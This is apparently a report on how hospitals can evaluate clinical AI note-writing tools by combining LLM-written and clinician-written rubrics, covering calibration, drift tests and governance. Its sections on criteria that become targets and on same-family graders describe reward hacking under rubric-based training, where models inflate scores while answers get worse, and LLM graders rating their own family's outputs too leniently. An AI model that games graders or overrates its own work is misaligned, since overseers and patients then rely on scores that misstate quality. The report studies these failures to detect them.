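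At least a quarter of the clinical scores for Hyperscribe's later versions were a perfect 100, and no choice of bands can separate notes with the same score.

Taking clinicians away from that top band because the LLM found nothing wrong there can make the estimate less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested quotas that gave fewer human labels to bands where the automatic scores suggested little variation. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the quotas cut the top band from 25 human labels to 5 because its automatic scores were almost all close to 1, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported by their evidence. A rubric that omits the kidney-function test would likewise put answers that miss the test in the top band.

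Quotas based on a paid pilot did worse than quotas based on the scores alone for all 19 systems. A half-and-half mixture of the two did better than the score-based quotas for 17 systems, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

A sample that measures each system's average more accurately may be less reliable for choosing between systems. Score-based quotas gave more accurate averages than proportional sampling for 13 of the 19 systems, but picked the best system less often (97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1%). A hospital comparing two versions of a system should test both on the same cases and apply the formulas to the change in score, which usually varies much less than the scores themselves.

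### Dividing clinician rubrics among groups of cases

One average over all cases can hide a specialty in which the LLM's rubrics are badly wrong. To prevent this, the hospital can divide its cases into strata, such as specialties or levels of urgency, and set a number of clinician rubrics for each. Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall average by making each number proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its s_D. Where clinicians' pay differs, the hospital also divides by the square root of the cost per rubric, so a specialty whose rubrics cost twice as much gets about 29% fewer.

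The hospital can add a weight for harm. In this illustrative division of 475 clinician rubrics, the last column gives high-acuity visits three times the weight of other visits.

| Stratum | Cases | s_D | In proportion to size | Allowing for s_D | Allowing for s_D and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine primary care | 4,000 | 18 | 380 | 341 | 304 |
| Psychiatry | 800 | 28 | 76 | 106 | 95 |
| High-acuity visits | 200 | 30 | 19 | 28 | 76 |

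With 19 rubrics, the correction for high-acuity visits has a standard error of 6.9 points, which is too large for the correction to be much use. With 76, the standard error falls to 3.4. Using 76 raises the standard error of the overall correction only slightly, from 0.94 under proportional allocation to 0.96. The weight of three can't be calculated from a formula because it is a judgement about what matters.

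When the hospital samples some strata more heavily than others, it should average the differences within each stratum and then weight each average by the stratum's share of cases. In the last column, high-acuity visits are 16% of the calibration set but only 4% of the cases. Suppose the LLM's rubrics score 15 points too high on those visits and 5 points too high elsewhere. A plain average of the differences gives a correction of 6.6 points, while weighting by share of cases gives the correct figure of 5.4. Wang and Li do the equivalent for individual items by dividing each human-minus-LLM difference by that item's chance of being sampled.

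Every specialty also needs a minimum number of rubrics, or the smallest will get one or none. Two rubrics are enough to calculate a standard deviation, but not a reliable one. If s_D is 20 points, ten rubrics give a standard error of 6.3 points for that specialty. Assigning ten to each of Hyperscribe's 35 specialty categories would use 350 of the 475 rubrics and leave 125 for where the risk is greatest. A hospital of that size would do better to merge similar small specialties and report them together.

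Methods for dividing a budget among LLM judges cannot determine how many clinician rubrics are needed. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) query the judge more often on answers whose scores vary more, and reach the same accuracy with about half the queries of the closest practical alternatives. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several judges with different prices, and show that the best judge for each item is the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. Both papers treat a judge's errors as random noise that averages to zero. On that assumption, an LLM at 7 cents would be chosen over a clinician at $29.50 unless its scores had more than 400 times the variance, so the rule would almost never select a clinician. The methods are useful for reducing noise in the grader, but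 if a rubric is missing a criterion, answers that fail it lose no points, however many times the LLM grades them.

### What the formula leaves out

A rare, severe error hardly affects an average. Suppose one note in 200 contains a dangerous mistake, and those notes score 100 under the LLM's rubrics but 40 under clinicians' rubrics. The LLM's average would be 0.3 points too high, well inside the margin of error. About 61 of the 12,300 LLM-scored cases would contain such a mistake. The 427 calibration cases would include about two, with a 12% chance of none. If the error occurred in one note per thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 clinician cases for a 95% chance of including at least one example. Looking for such errors directly takes less clinician time. For instance, clinicians could read notes about high-risk drugs that passed the LLM's rubrics. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge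 that a correct average can conceal errors in subgroups and at the extremes, and suggest checking the differences between LLM and clinician scores separately for each tenth of the score range.

The correction also applies to the average score, not to individual notes. It might lower a system's score from 92 to 85 without indicating which notes lost points or why. A developer who wants to fix the system needs to know, for instance, that it omits follow-up tests, and only a rubric with a criterion for follow-up tests can show that. To find such faults, the hospital needs a different calculation. If a fault affects 5% of notes, the hospital needs 59 clinician cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, however precise its average is. A team in early development may learn more from reading 59 cases carefully than from estimating the average with a standard error of 1 point.

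The formula treats the clinicians' scores as correct. Part of s_D is disagreement that would exist between any two clinicians, so even an excellent LLM would not bring it to zero. Having a second clinician write a rubric for the same case would average out some of this disagreement. But for the corrected average, it is always better to spend the same money on a rubric for another case, because that reduces all of the variance instead of part of it. The hospital still needs two clinicians on some cases to measure the human baseline.

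Collecting more rubrics does not correct a bias that clinicians share. Choi and colleagues work out the effect for accept-or-reject decisions. If 90% of notes are truly acceptable, and clinicians accept 95% of those and 10% of the rest, they will accept 86.5% overall. More clinician rubrics would make the estimate more precise, but it would center on 86.5% instead of 90%. Correcting the bias requires a better standard for at least some cases, such as a panel that settles disagreements, and c_C should then include the panel's cost. Landesberg and Narayan leave the choice of expert outside their method and call it a governance question.

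## Detecting when the mix has stopped working

A correction measured on a calibration set applies to the system, grader and patients in that set. If a hospital finds that notes score 7 points too high on an LLM's rubrics, that figure is for one version of the system, graded by one model, on one mix of visits. When any of these changes, the true excess may change too. The hospital can't detect this from the LLM-rubric scores alone, so it also needs new outputs scored with clinicians' rubrics.

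### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan propose a simple check. For each new case, the hospital predicts the clinician score from the LLM score, here by subtracting 7, and then subtracts this prediction from the actual clinician score to get the residual. If the calibration still holds, the residuals average zero, apart from sampling error.

Suppose the hospital measured its correction on 427 cases and now tests two later versions of its system on 100 new cases each. As in the earlier sample-size example, the differences between clinician and LLM scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The hospital decided beforehand to tolerate an error of up to 6 points.

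| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Average LLM score | 93 | 96 |
| Predicted clinician score | 86 | 89 |
| Actual clinician score | 85 | 80 |
| Mean residual | −1 | −9 |
| 95% interval | −5.4 to 3.4 | −13.4 to −4.6 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The first update passes because its interval includes zero and stays within the 6-point limit. Without the limit, almost any update would pass if the sample were very small. With five cases, the interval would extend about 18 points either way.

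Between the two updates, the LLM's average rose by 3 points while the clinicians' fell by 5. The hospital could replace its 7-point correction with the 16 points measured on the latest cases. But Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding the system's absolute score until someone has recalibrated it properly, because shifting every score by a constant corrects only the average.

In one experiment with five versions of an AI assistant, an LLM judge was calibrated on one version's answers and the calibration was tested on the other four. Three passed: a rerun of the same model, a larger model and a version with a different prompt. The fourth version was deliberately unhelpful, and the calibrated judge overrated it by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to GPT-5's reference scores (a mean residual of −0.31). The ranking of the versions remained valid, but the unhelpful version's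 score was unusable.

With the spread assumed above, ten cases would probably reveal a 31-point shift. Ordinary updates are likely to cause smaller shifts. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 expert-scored cases per system. In the hospital's example, 50 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 8 points, and 200 cases give the same chance of detecting a shift of about 5 points.

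Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twelve monthly tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one failure when nothing has changed, so the hospital should use a stricter level for each test.

A failed test does not identify the cause. The table lists the likely ones.

| What changed | Why the calibration fails | Visible sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader or its instructions | It is stricter on some kinds of criteria and more lenient on others | Scores jump although the notes are the same | Regrade stored notes with both graders, and have clinicians grade a sample by hand | Keep the old grader, or recalibrate |
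| The grader or rubric author now comes from the system's model family | The grader may favour its family's answers; the rubrics may share the system's omissions | One vendor's systems lead only under that vendor's grader or rubrics | Repeat the scoring with another family | Change the grader or author, and make criteria easier to check |
| Developers tuned the system to the rubrics | The system meets the criteria without improving | Scores rise on familiar rubrics and fall on unseen ones | Score outputs with unseen clinician rubrics | Stop using the familiar rubrics as a test |
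| The system | It makes new kinds of errors that the LLM's rubrics miss | LLM scores hold steady while clinicians correct more notes | Mean-residual test on the new version | Recalibrate for that version |
| The patients or documents | The LLM's rubrics omit what matters for the new group | The mix of cases no longer resembles the calibration set | Mean-residual test on new cases, by group | Write clinician rubrics for the new group |

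### A new grader

Replacing the grader can change a system's score by several points even if the system stays the same. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to build medical models with public data and code, used Google's Gemma-4-31B to grade HealthBench instead of the original GPT-4.1. The table compares scores for one model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Grader | All cases | Hard cases | Consensus criteria |
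|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma gave scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 across all cases and 11.6 points higher on the hard ones, but 6.4 points lower on the 34 consensus criteria, which apply across many conversations. Because these differences run in opposite directions, no single correction can remove them. GPT-4.1 graded a separate set of answers from the same model, which might explain a little of the gap, but Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers and still differed by 6 to 16 points.

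The usual agreement check would not have shown that Gemma was more lenient on the case-specific criteria, because it covers only the consensus criteria. On those, Gemma's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.698, above the physicians' own 0.672 and close to GPT-4.1's published 0.709.

This matters for the mix because clinicians and LLMs tend to write different kinds of criteria. Suppose patient-specific criteria carry 80% of the weight in clinicians' rubrics but only 40% in an LLM's, and a new grader scores those criteria 7 points higher and general ones 6 points lower. Scores then rise by 4.4 points on the clinicians' rubrics and fall by 0.8 points on the LLM's. The LLM's rubrics used to score 7 points higher than the clinicians', but the gap is now about 2 points. A hospital that keeps subtracting 7 from scores on the LLM's rubrics will report them about 5 points too low.

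The mean-residual test would detect that shift, but it can miss a uniform change in scores. If the new grader adds 5 points to every score, the gap between the two kinds of rubric stays at 7 and the residuals still average zero. Clinicians therefore need to grade some notes by hand whenever the grader changes.

A grader's errors can also depend on the type of document. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on four sets of German hospital documents that experts had already assessed. They then calculated what would have happened if a well-performing judge had replaced the experts for each kind of task.

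- When rating documents on general criteria such as accuracy, the judge chose a different category from the experts 57.2% of the time.
- When comparing two discharge summaries, it changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons.
- When looking for errors in patient letters, it missed about 10% of those that experts considered major or critical.

Some of the changed ratings reflect ordinary disagreement, since the experts also differed from one another. But the judge also made systematic errors, and their direction could differ between document types. It rated the criterion "useful" about half a point too high on report summaries and 0.2 points too low on nursing summaries. A correction measured on one type of document may therefore make scores for another type less accurate.

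Changing the grader's instructions has similar risks. When Pakull and colleagues added detailed rules for each criterion, the models' ratings moved further from the experts', although four of the six models found more errors in the patient letters. A hospital that rewrites its grading prompt should regrade a stored set of notes, as it would after changing the model.

### Graders and systems from the same family

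Hospitals may use one vendor's models both to write notes and to grade them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models from five families answer the same questions and grade all the answers, including their own. They compared how often each model marked a failed criterion as met in its own answers and in answers from other families.

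On HealthBench, where no certain verdicts exist, the reference was the majority vote of five large models. With each model's general strictness accounted for, GPT-5 scored its own answers between 4 and 5 points too high, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high. Six of the 12 models graded their own answers more leniently, but four, including both Llama models, graded theirs more harshly.

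The bias was stronger for criteria with negative points than for those with positive points. It was also strong for communication, global health and emergency referrals, and weaker for following instructions. A grader with this bias could miss serious errors in its own emergency advice. In a separate test with instructions that software could check, a majority vote of five models reduced the bias but did not remove it.

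Part of GPT-5's bonus might be deserved if it understood its answers better than the other models did. That explanation doesn't apply to programming problems, where tests settle whether the code works. On those problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as code from other families. Landesberg and Narayan also found that GPT-4o-mini rated its own code 6.5 points too high out of 100, even after calibration.

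*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) found no such preference. The study used two models from different families, each at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded every answer three times. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%.

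The graders' agreement seems to have depended mostly on the official answers. On 12 of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer left agreement almost unchanged (an intraclass correlation of 0.880 before and 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered the correlation to 0.628 and raised scores by about 7 points out of 100.

The two studies may be compatible. A grader can easily compare an answer with an official one, but it is hard to work out whether code will pass a test, even though the result is objective. Self-preference may have more influence when the grader cannot easily check the criterion. This is only a possible explanation, because Lin used newer models and fewer questions, and had no human raters. For a visit note, "records the new dose, 20 mg" is a safer criterion for a same-family grader than "communicates the plan clearly".

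Choosing a judge from another model family may not be enough to avoid bias. Experts in the German audit preferred human-written discharge summaries in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge chosen for the comparison task preferred them in only 66.3%. All six judges were biased towards LLM-written summaries, and the model that wrote them was not the most biased. Pakull and colleagues attribute this to a shared preference for the style of LLM output.

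These studies measured how graders treat answers. They did not test whether the model that writes a rubric overlooks the same things as the system being tested. In the HealthBench part of the study by Pombal and colleagues, physicians had written the criteria. Because LLMs share many errors, an LLM could plausibly leave the kidney-function test out of both the rubric and the note, but this is an inference.

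A hospital could measure the effect by having models from two vendors write both the rubrics and the notes. Clinicians' rubrics for the same notes would serve as the reference, and a third vendor's model would be the grader. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Points above the clinicians' score | Vendor A's notes | Vendor B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's rubrics | 9 | 6 |
| Vendor B's rubrics | 7 | 8 |

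Rubrics overrate notes from the same vendor's models by 8.5 points on average and notes from the other vendor's models by 6.5, so sharing a vendor adds 2 points. The Hyperscribe study already has the data for one row of a table of these differences, because it used both o3's rubrics and clinicians' rubrics to score notes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Criteria that become targets

A criterion loses value as a test once developers adjust the system to meet it. Suppose they notice that notes lose points for omitting kidney-function tests and instruct the system to mention one whenever a patient takes lisinopril. Every note now meets the criterion and the score rises, but notes of visits where the doctor ordered no test contain an invented order, which no criterion penalises. A clinician writing a new rubric for one of those visits might well penalise it.

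Reinforcement learning can do the same thing automatically. A model produces many answers, a grader scores them against rubrics, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the result for a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench. The model's score on the benchmark's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. After training, it answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

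Adding up points makes this possible. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 cases to see how the score would change. Naming a relevant item without analysing it gained 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lost only 0.9, so an answer could do both and still gain. The researchers then grouped related criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure. With this scoring rule in training, the consensus score reached 36.8, which was better than 26.0 but far below the untrained model's.

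An LLM rather than clinicians produced these scores. Two LLM judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Physicians had written both sets of HealthBench criteria, so clinician authorship alone did not prevent the misleading rise. Unseen clinician rubrics should include criteria for whether the main decision is right and easy to find. Clinicians should also compare some outputs without a rubric.

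Training can also exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training and three stronger models checked its verdicts. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Many of these criteria had several requirements, and the answer met only some of them. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model.

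*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a way to distinguish overfitting from ordinary grader bias. A grader with a fixed bias is wrong by a constant amount, so that bias cannot make one score fall while another rises. The study applies this reasoning to two graders, but it also works for two sets of rubrics. If a system's score rises on familiar rubrics but falls on unseen clinician rubrics, the system has probably been fitted to the familiar ones.

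Answers that grow longer are another warning sign, which a hospital can track for free. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that only about half of their models' gains on HealthBench remained after adjusting for longer answers. Shortening the answers may not solve the problem, though. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting answer length by 42% left the consensus score about the same.

Training on rubrics can still produce real improvement. Nagar and colleagues used the same LLM process to write rubrics for training and testing, and their model's score rose from 75.3% to 84.9%, ahead of GPT-5's 77.8%. Its score on HealthBench rose less, from 36.4% to 41.5%, but that gain is more convincing because physicians outside the project wrote the criteria.

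Manual prompt changes are slower than reinforcement learning and probably do less damage, although these studies did not measure them. In both cases, the hospital should keep a set of clinician rubrics hidden from developers and give them only the total score. Once developers know which criteria their notes failed, they can tune to those criteria, and the hospital needs a new hidden set.

### Changed systems and patients

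A calibration can become invalid even if the cases stay the same. Suppose an early version of a system mainly gets doses wrong, which both the clinicians' and the LLM's rubrics detect. The updated system gets doses right but starts to omit follow-up tests, which only the clinicians' rubrics detect. Its score then rises on the LLM's rubrics but not on the clinicians'. Ceiling compression makes this harder to notice, because a score already near 100 has little room to rise.

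When the hospital reruns its clinician rubrics on a new version of the system, it should add some new rubrics, because the old ones may focus on faults the system no longer has.

Extending an evaluation to new patients requires new cases, and possibly different clinicians. In a blinded comparison by Nagar and colleagues, two spine surgeons preferred the new model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of pairs, while two family doctors assessing patients with obesity preferred it in 48.0%. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, whereas the family doctors considered exhaustive investigations a poor use of resources. Both the doctors and the patients differed, so the study cannot show which mattered more. Either difference would be a reason to recalibrate before extending a system from surgery to primary care.

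An overall residual of zero can hide such a problem. If the mean residual is +2 points on 90 routine cases and −18 on 10 high-acuity cases, the two cancel out. The hospital should report the residual for each important group and sample extra cases from any new group. It can also compare the current mix of specialties and visit types with the calibration set, which takes none of the clinicians' time.

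Some changes, such as a vendor's update to an underlying model, come without notice. To catch these, clinicians can write rubrics for four randomly chosen new cases each week. At the Hyperscribe pace, this takes a little over two hours a week and yields 52 cases a quarter, enough for a mean-residual test.

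## Who sets the proportion and what they must record

Shah and colleagues call the share of criteria written by clinicians "a governance parameter" but do not specify who should control it. A named person or group needs to decide whether clinicians should keep writing rubrics for new cases every week, because developers, clinicians, hospitals and patients gain and lose different things when the share changes.

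### Who gains from a low share

Developers gain the most from LLM-generated rubrics, which let them test more versions in less time. They can also advertise a higher score when a rubric leaves out a criterion their system would do poorly on. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a team whose system has just scored 95 has little reason to pay clinicians to look for faults in it.

Clinicians who write rubrics should advise on the share of clinician-authored criteria but not set it alone, because workload and pay can affect which share they prefer. The 20 Hyperscribe clinicians logged an average of 46 hours each. If a hospital adds that much unpaid work to full clinics, its clinicians have a reason to accept a lower share or to rush. If it pays them by the hour, they have a mild reason to prefer a higher share.

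Hospitals suffer when an evaluation misses errors, but they also save money by checking less. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) describes continuous monitoring as perhaps one of the most resource-intensive parts of following recent US advice. A manager who wants a lower share of clinician-authored criteria can make clinicians look more expensive by choosing a higher hourly rate. Shah and colleagues assumed $100 an hour, while Liao and Chen used $300 for a physician consultant in their University of Wisconsin lecture, *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*. At the higher rate, a Hyperscribe clinician rubric would cost about $168 instead of $56.

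Patients bear the harm from missed errors, and usually nobody asks them about the evaluation.

### Who may lower it

Most of these pressures push the clinician share down, so raising it should be easy and lowering it should require several people to agree. General advice on AI governance supports naming those people in advance. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit "go/no-go thresholds" and clarity about who has control and how problems escalate. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, recommends that health systems define who is responsible for the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes a responsibility matrix for tools bought from vendors. A matrix for the clinician share could look like this.

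| Decision | Who may propose it | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the clinician share | Any clinician, developer or safety officer | The evaluation owner |
| Lower the clinician share | The evaluation owner | The clinical safety lead, a clinician from the affected service who writes no rubrics, and a patient representative |
| Change the grader or the model that writes rubrics | The developer or the evaluation owner | The clinical safety lead, after both models have processed the same stored cases |
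| Release a version that failed its test | The head of the affected service | The clinical safety lead and the chief medical officer, in writing, for 30 days at most |

The evaluation owner is one named person who works for neither the development team nor the vendor. Anyone who lowers the share should record the reason, the agreement figures that support it, and a review date.

A small hospital may have to let the vendor run the tests, but its own clinicians can still write the calibration rubrics, and the hospital can withhold those rubrics from the vendor's developers.

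### The Hyperscribe governance loop

In their governance paper, Shah and colleagues describe how Canvas Medical manages Hyperscribe once practices are using it.

1. Clinicians comment in free text during or after real visits.
2. The project team investigates each comment. The system logs every stage, from transcript to chart entry, so the team can find the stage at which an error began.
3. Engineers change that stage.
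4. The new version writes notes for all 823 test cases, and the grader scores them against the rubrics.
5. The team compares the scores with those of earlier versions before it releases anything.

Technical monitoring and cost tracking happen at the same time. Hyperscribe took a median of 8.1 seconds to process each segment of audio. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, usually output in the wrong format. Automatic retries recovered 94.2% of these, so 99.6% of attempts finished. The 99.6% figure measures reliability, not clinical quality, because a finished note can still omit the kidney-function test.

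Cost tracking led Canvas to move the simpler steps to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20% to 30%. The saving gave the company a reason to approve the change, which is why a test before release matters. The rubrics let it check whether the notes got worse. The median score was 94.7% before the change and 94.8% after. A large loss of quality therefore seems unlikely, but ceiling compression could have hidden a small one.

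In the study by Shah and colleagues, the medians for versions 2 to 4 were 0.1 to 0.7 points below the first version's. The study does not give a pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether a fall of 0.7 counts as a failure. Liao and Chen recommend fixing metrics and success thresholds in advance to prevent "metric shopping", or choosing the measure after seeing which one looks best.

### What the feedback found

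Clinicians left 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop works.

The monthly counts are not reported, but the smallest that fit the percentages are 11 error reports among 14 comments in September and 6 among 20 in December. Even with counts that small, the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 19 to 78 percentage points.

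The percentages are also calculated from comments, not visits. If the 11 reports came from 200 visits and the 6 from 100, errors reported per visit would have risen from 5.5% to 6%. Shah and colleagues point out that comments kept arriving, which is some evidence against users having given up, but they acknowledge that early adopters may be unusually engaged. No group of practices used Hyperscribe without the loop, so the study can't separate the effect of the team's fixes from that of better underlying models.

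The content of the comments is more useful than the trend, because some of the problems could not have appeared in a rubric score.

- The 22 comments on workflow led the team to redesign the recording controls and add a status indicator. Shah and colleagues describe these faults as "invisible" to the rubrics.
- Another 18 comments concerned the level of detail. Some notes were almost a transcript and others were too compressed. A fixed rubric contains its author's preference, and the clinician using the system may want the opposite. The team let users specify their own.
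- In a list of ways to classify feedback, Shah and colleagues give "cross-patient data contamination", with an unclear root cause, as an example of an issue that needs extended research. They provide no count or further details. If one patient's information did enter another's chart, tests that process each case separately might never reproduce it.

Rubrics could have caught other problems, such as one-sentence treatment plans or a relative's history recorded as the patient's own, if the test cases had included them. A hospital should turn comments about such problems into new cases with clinician-authored rubrics, but keep those cases out of the calibration set, which has to stay a random sample.

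Someone also has to decide whether a complaint describes a fault. The published table lists 19 investigation outcomes. Six were product improvements and seven were "customer education", meaning that the system worked as designed and the user expected something else. Some of those seven were probably misunderstandings, but Canvas built the system, sorted the complaints and reported the results. When a vendor classifies a complaint as a misunderstanding, a clinician at the hospital should review the decision.

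One vendor's account, even an honest one, doesn't show how well the loop would work elsewhere. Hyperscribe produces structured chart entries in stages, which makes errors easy to trace. A hospital that buys a system with free-text output and has no access to its logs could collect the same comments but might not be able to find what caused the errors.

### What official guidance requires

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is the main document for hospitals in the United States. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI's members include health systems and companies. Their guidance is voluntary and covers the main parts of an evaluation.

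| Subject | What Joint Commission and CHAI advise |
|---|---|
| Ownership | A formal governance structure with a designated technical lead; regular updates to the hospital's board |
| Local validation | Ask vendors how they tested the tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital |
| Monitoring | Test regularly, compare outputs with known parameters, and check more often when a tool informs or drives clinical decisions |
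| Changes | Agree with the vendor on a channel for reporting model updates, which may require an unplanned check |
| Human reference standard | No specific requirement for clinician-written criteria or a measured human baseline |

They suggest only periodic checks for tools that help with administration or documentation. This seems too lax for visit notes, since a wrong dose in a note can end up in the next prescription.

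CHAI (2026) followed this in May 2026 with eight playbooks of baseline controls for each organisation to adapt to its circumstances. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports.

The European Union has binding rules on AI, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, for which the previous date was 2 August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

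A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the amendment, an AI system intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A hospital's note-writing tool may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if it isn't itself a medical device.

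Technical standards could specify how to test these systems, but most are unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

Neither the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance nor the EU regulation sets a proportion or minimum number of clinician-authored rubrics. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the US recommendations align with themes in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled devices. A hospital whose tool counts as a medical device needs to check the FDA's requirements, and one in the UK needs to check those of NHS England and the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator.

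Researchers give more specific advice about human judgement, but they don't recommend a proportion either. Liao and Chen recommend calibrating LLM judges against people, recording the data and prompts, and watching for drift in both the judge and the system. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, concludes that LLM judges should support clinicians and not replace them. It describes a study that compared five LLM judges with experts on 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges matched the experts 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on whether it left something out and 70.0% on how much harm it could do.

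### A policy for an invented hospital group

Suppose a group of four hospitals uses three AI tools, one in each of three risk tiers. Its policy sets the limits below. The group chose these limits by judgement, using the sample-size formula to see the effect of each.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Drafts appointment letters | Drafts visit notes that a clinician signs | Sends medication advice to patients |
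| Minimum calibration cases | 60 | 200 | 400 |
| Minimum clinician share, counted in cases | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Margin of error on the correction to LLM scores | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing in the calibration set | 5% of outputs | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Largest fall in score allowed at release | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Clinician rubrics expire after | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

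The margins reuse the earlier assumption that clinician and LLM scores differ with a standard deviation of 20 points.

The policy needs both a number and a share of clinician cases. The number determines how precise the correction is and would be enough on statistical grounds alone. The share adds clinician cases as an evaluation grows, which usually happens because a tool has reached new clinics, where the old correction may be wrong. If the tier 2 evaluation grows from 2,000 cases to 5,000, the 10% minimum raises the clinician cases from 200 to 500.

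A second clinician writes rubrics for 50 calibration cases per tool to measure the human baseline. The clinicians write 810 rubrics in total, which takes about 450 hours at the Hyperscribe pace. In tier 3, they also read 50 outputs that got perfect scores on the LLM's rubrics, looking for omissions and possible harm, since LLM judges are weak at detecting both.

**Events that raise the share.** Each of these events requires 100 new clinician cases from the affected service:

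- a new grader or a new underlying model
- a new specialty or hospital
- a failed mean-residual test
- a serious incident involving the tool.

For tier 2, this raises the clinician share from 10% (200 of 2,000) to 14% (300 of 2,100). The share can return to the minimum only after the new cases pass the mean-residual test and everyone named in the responsibility matrix agrees.

A new version can be released only if the whole 95% interval for the change in its score on the clinicians' rubrics stays within the allowed fall. The group uses only clinicians' rubrics for this decision because a new version can invalidate the correction to the LLM's scores. It uses the LLM's rubrics to find specialties where scores dropped, so that clinicians know where to look.

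Suppose the developer offers a version of the note-writing tool that costs 25% less to run. Its score rises by 1 point on the LLM's rubrics but falls by 2 points on the 200 clinician rubrics, with an interval from −3.8 to −0.2. The version fails because the true fall could be more than the 3-point limit. If the fall really is 2 points, showing that it is within the limit would take about 450 more clinician rubrics, or 250 hours of work, so the developer would probably do better to fix the tool. The limit may not be relaxed after anyone has seen the result.

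**Expiry.** An expired rubric stops counting towards the minimum until a clinician rereads it and confirms or corrects it. If 60 of the 200 tier 2 rubrics expire, the clinician share drops to 7% and the group cannot release a new version. This gives the developer a reason to have clinicians reread rubrics on time. A rubric also expires immediately if a relevant guideline or drug label changes.

### What to publish beside a score

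Two vendors could both advertise a score of 95% even though one used only LLM-generated rubrics and the other only clinician-written ones. A buyer can compare the scores only if each vendor states how it produced its score. The hospital group's entry for its note-writing tool might read as follows.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | 12 clinicians from four specialties, working from scratch and paid by the hospital; an LLM wrote the rest |
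| Models | Name, version and date of the models that write the notes, write the rubrics and grade; prompts available on request |
| Clinician share and its unit | 10% of cases (200 of 2,000), or 11% of rubrics (250 of 2,250) |
| Human baseline | Median tau of 0.45 between two clinicians and 0.41 between a clinician and the LLM, on 50 cases |
| Score | 78 after correction, with a margin of 3 points either way; 85 on the LLM's rubrics alone |
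| Spread of LLM-rubric scores | Median 95, middle half 81 to 100, with 27% perfect |
| Conflicts of interest | The vendor paid for none of the evaluation; one rubric author owns shares in the vendor |
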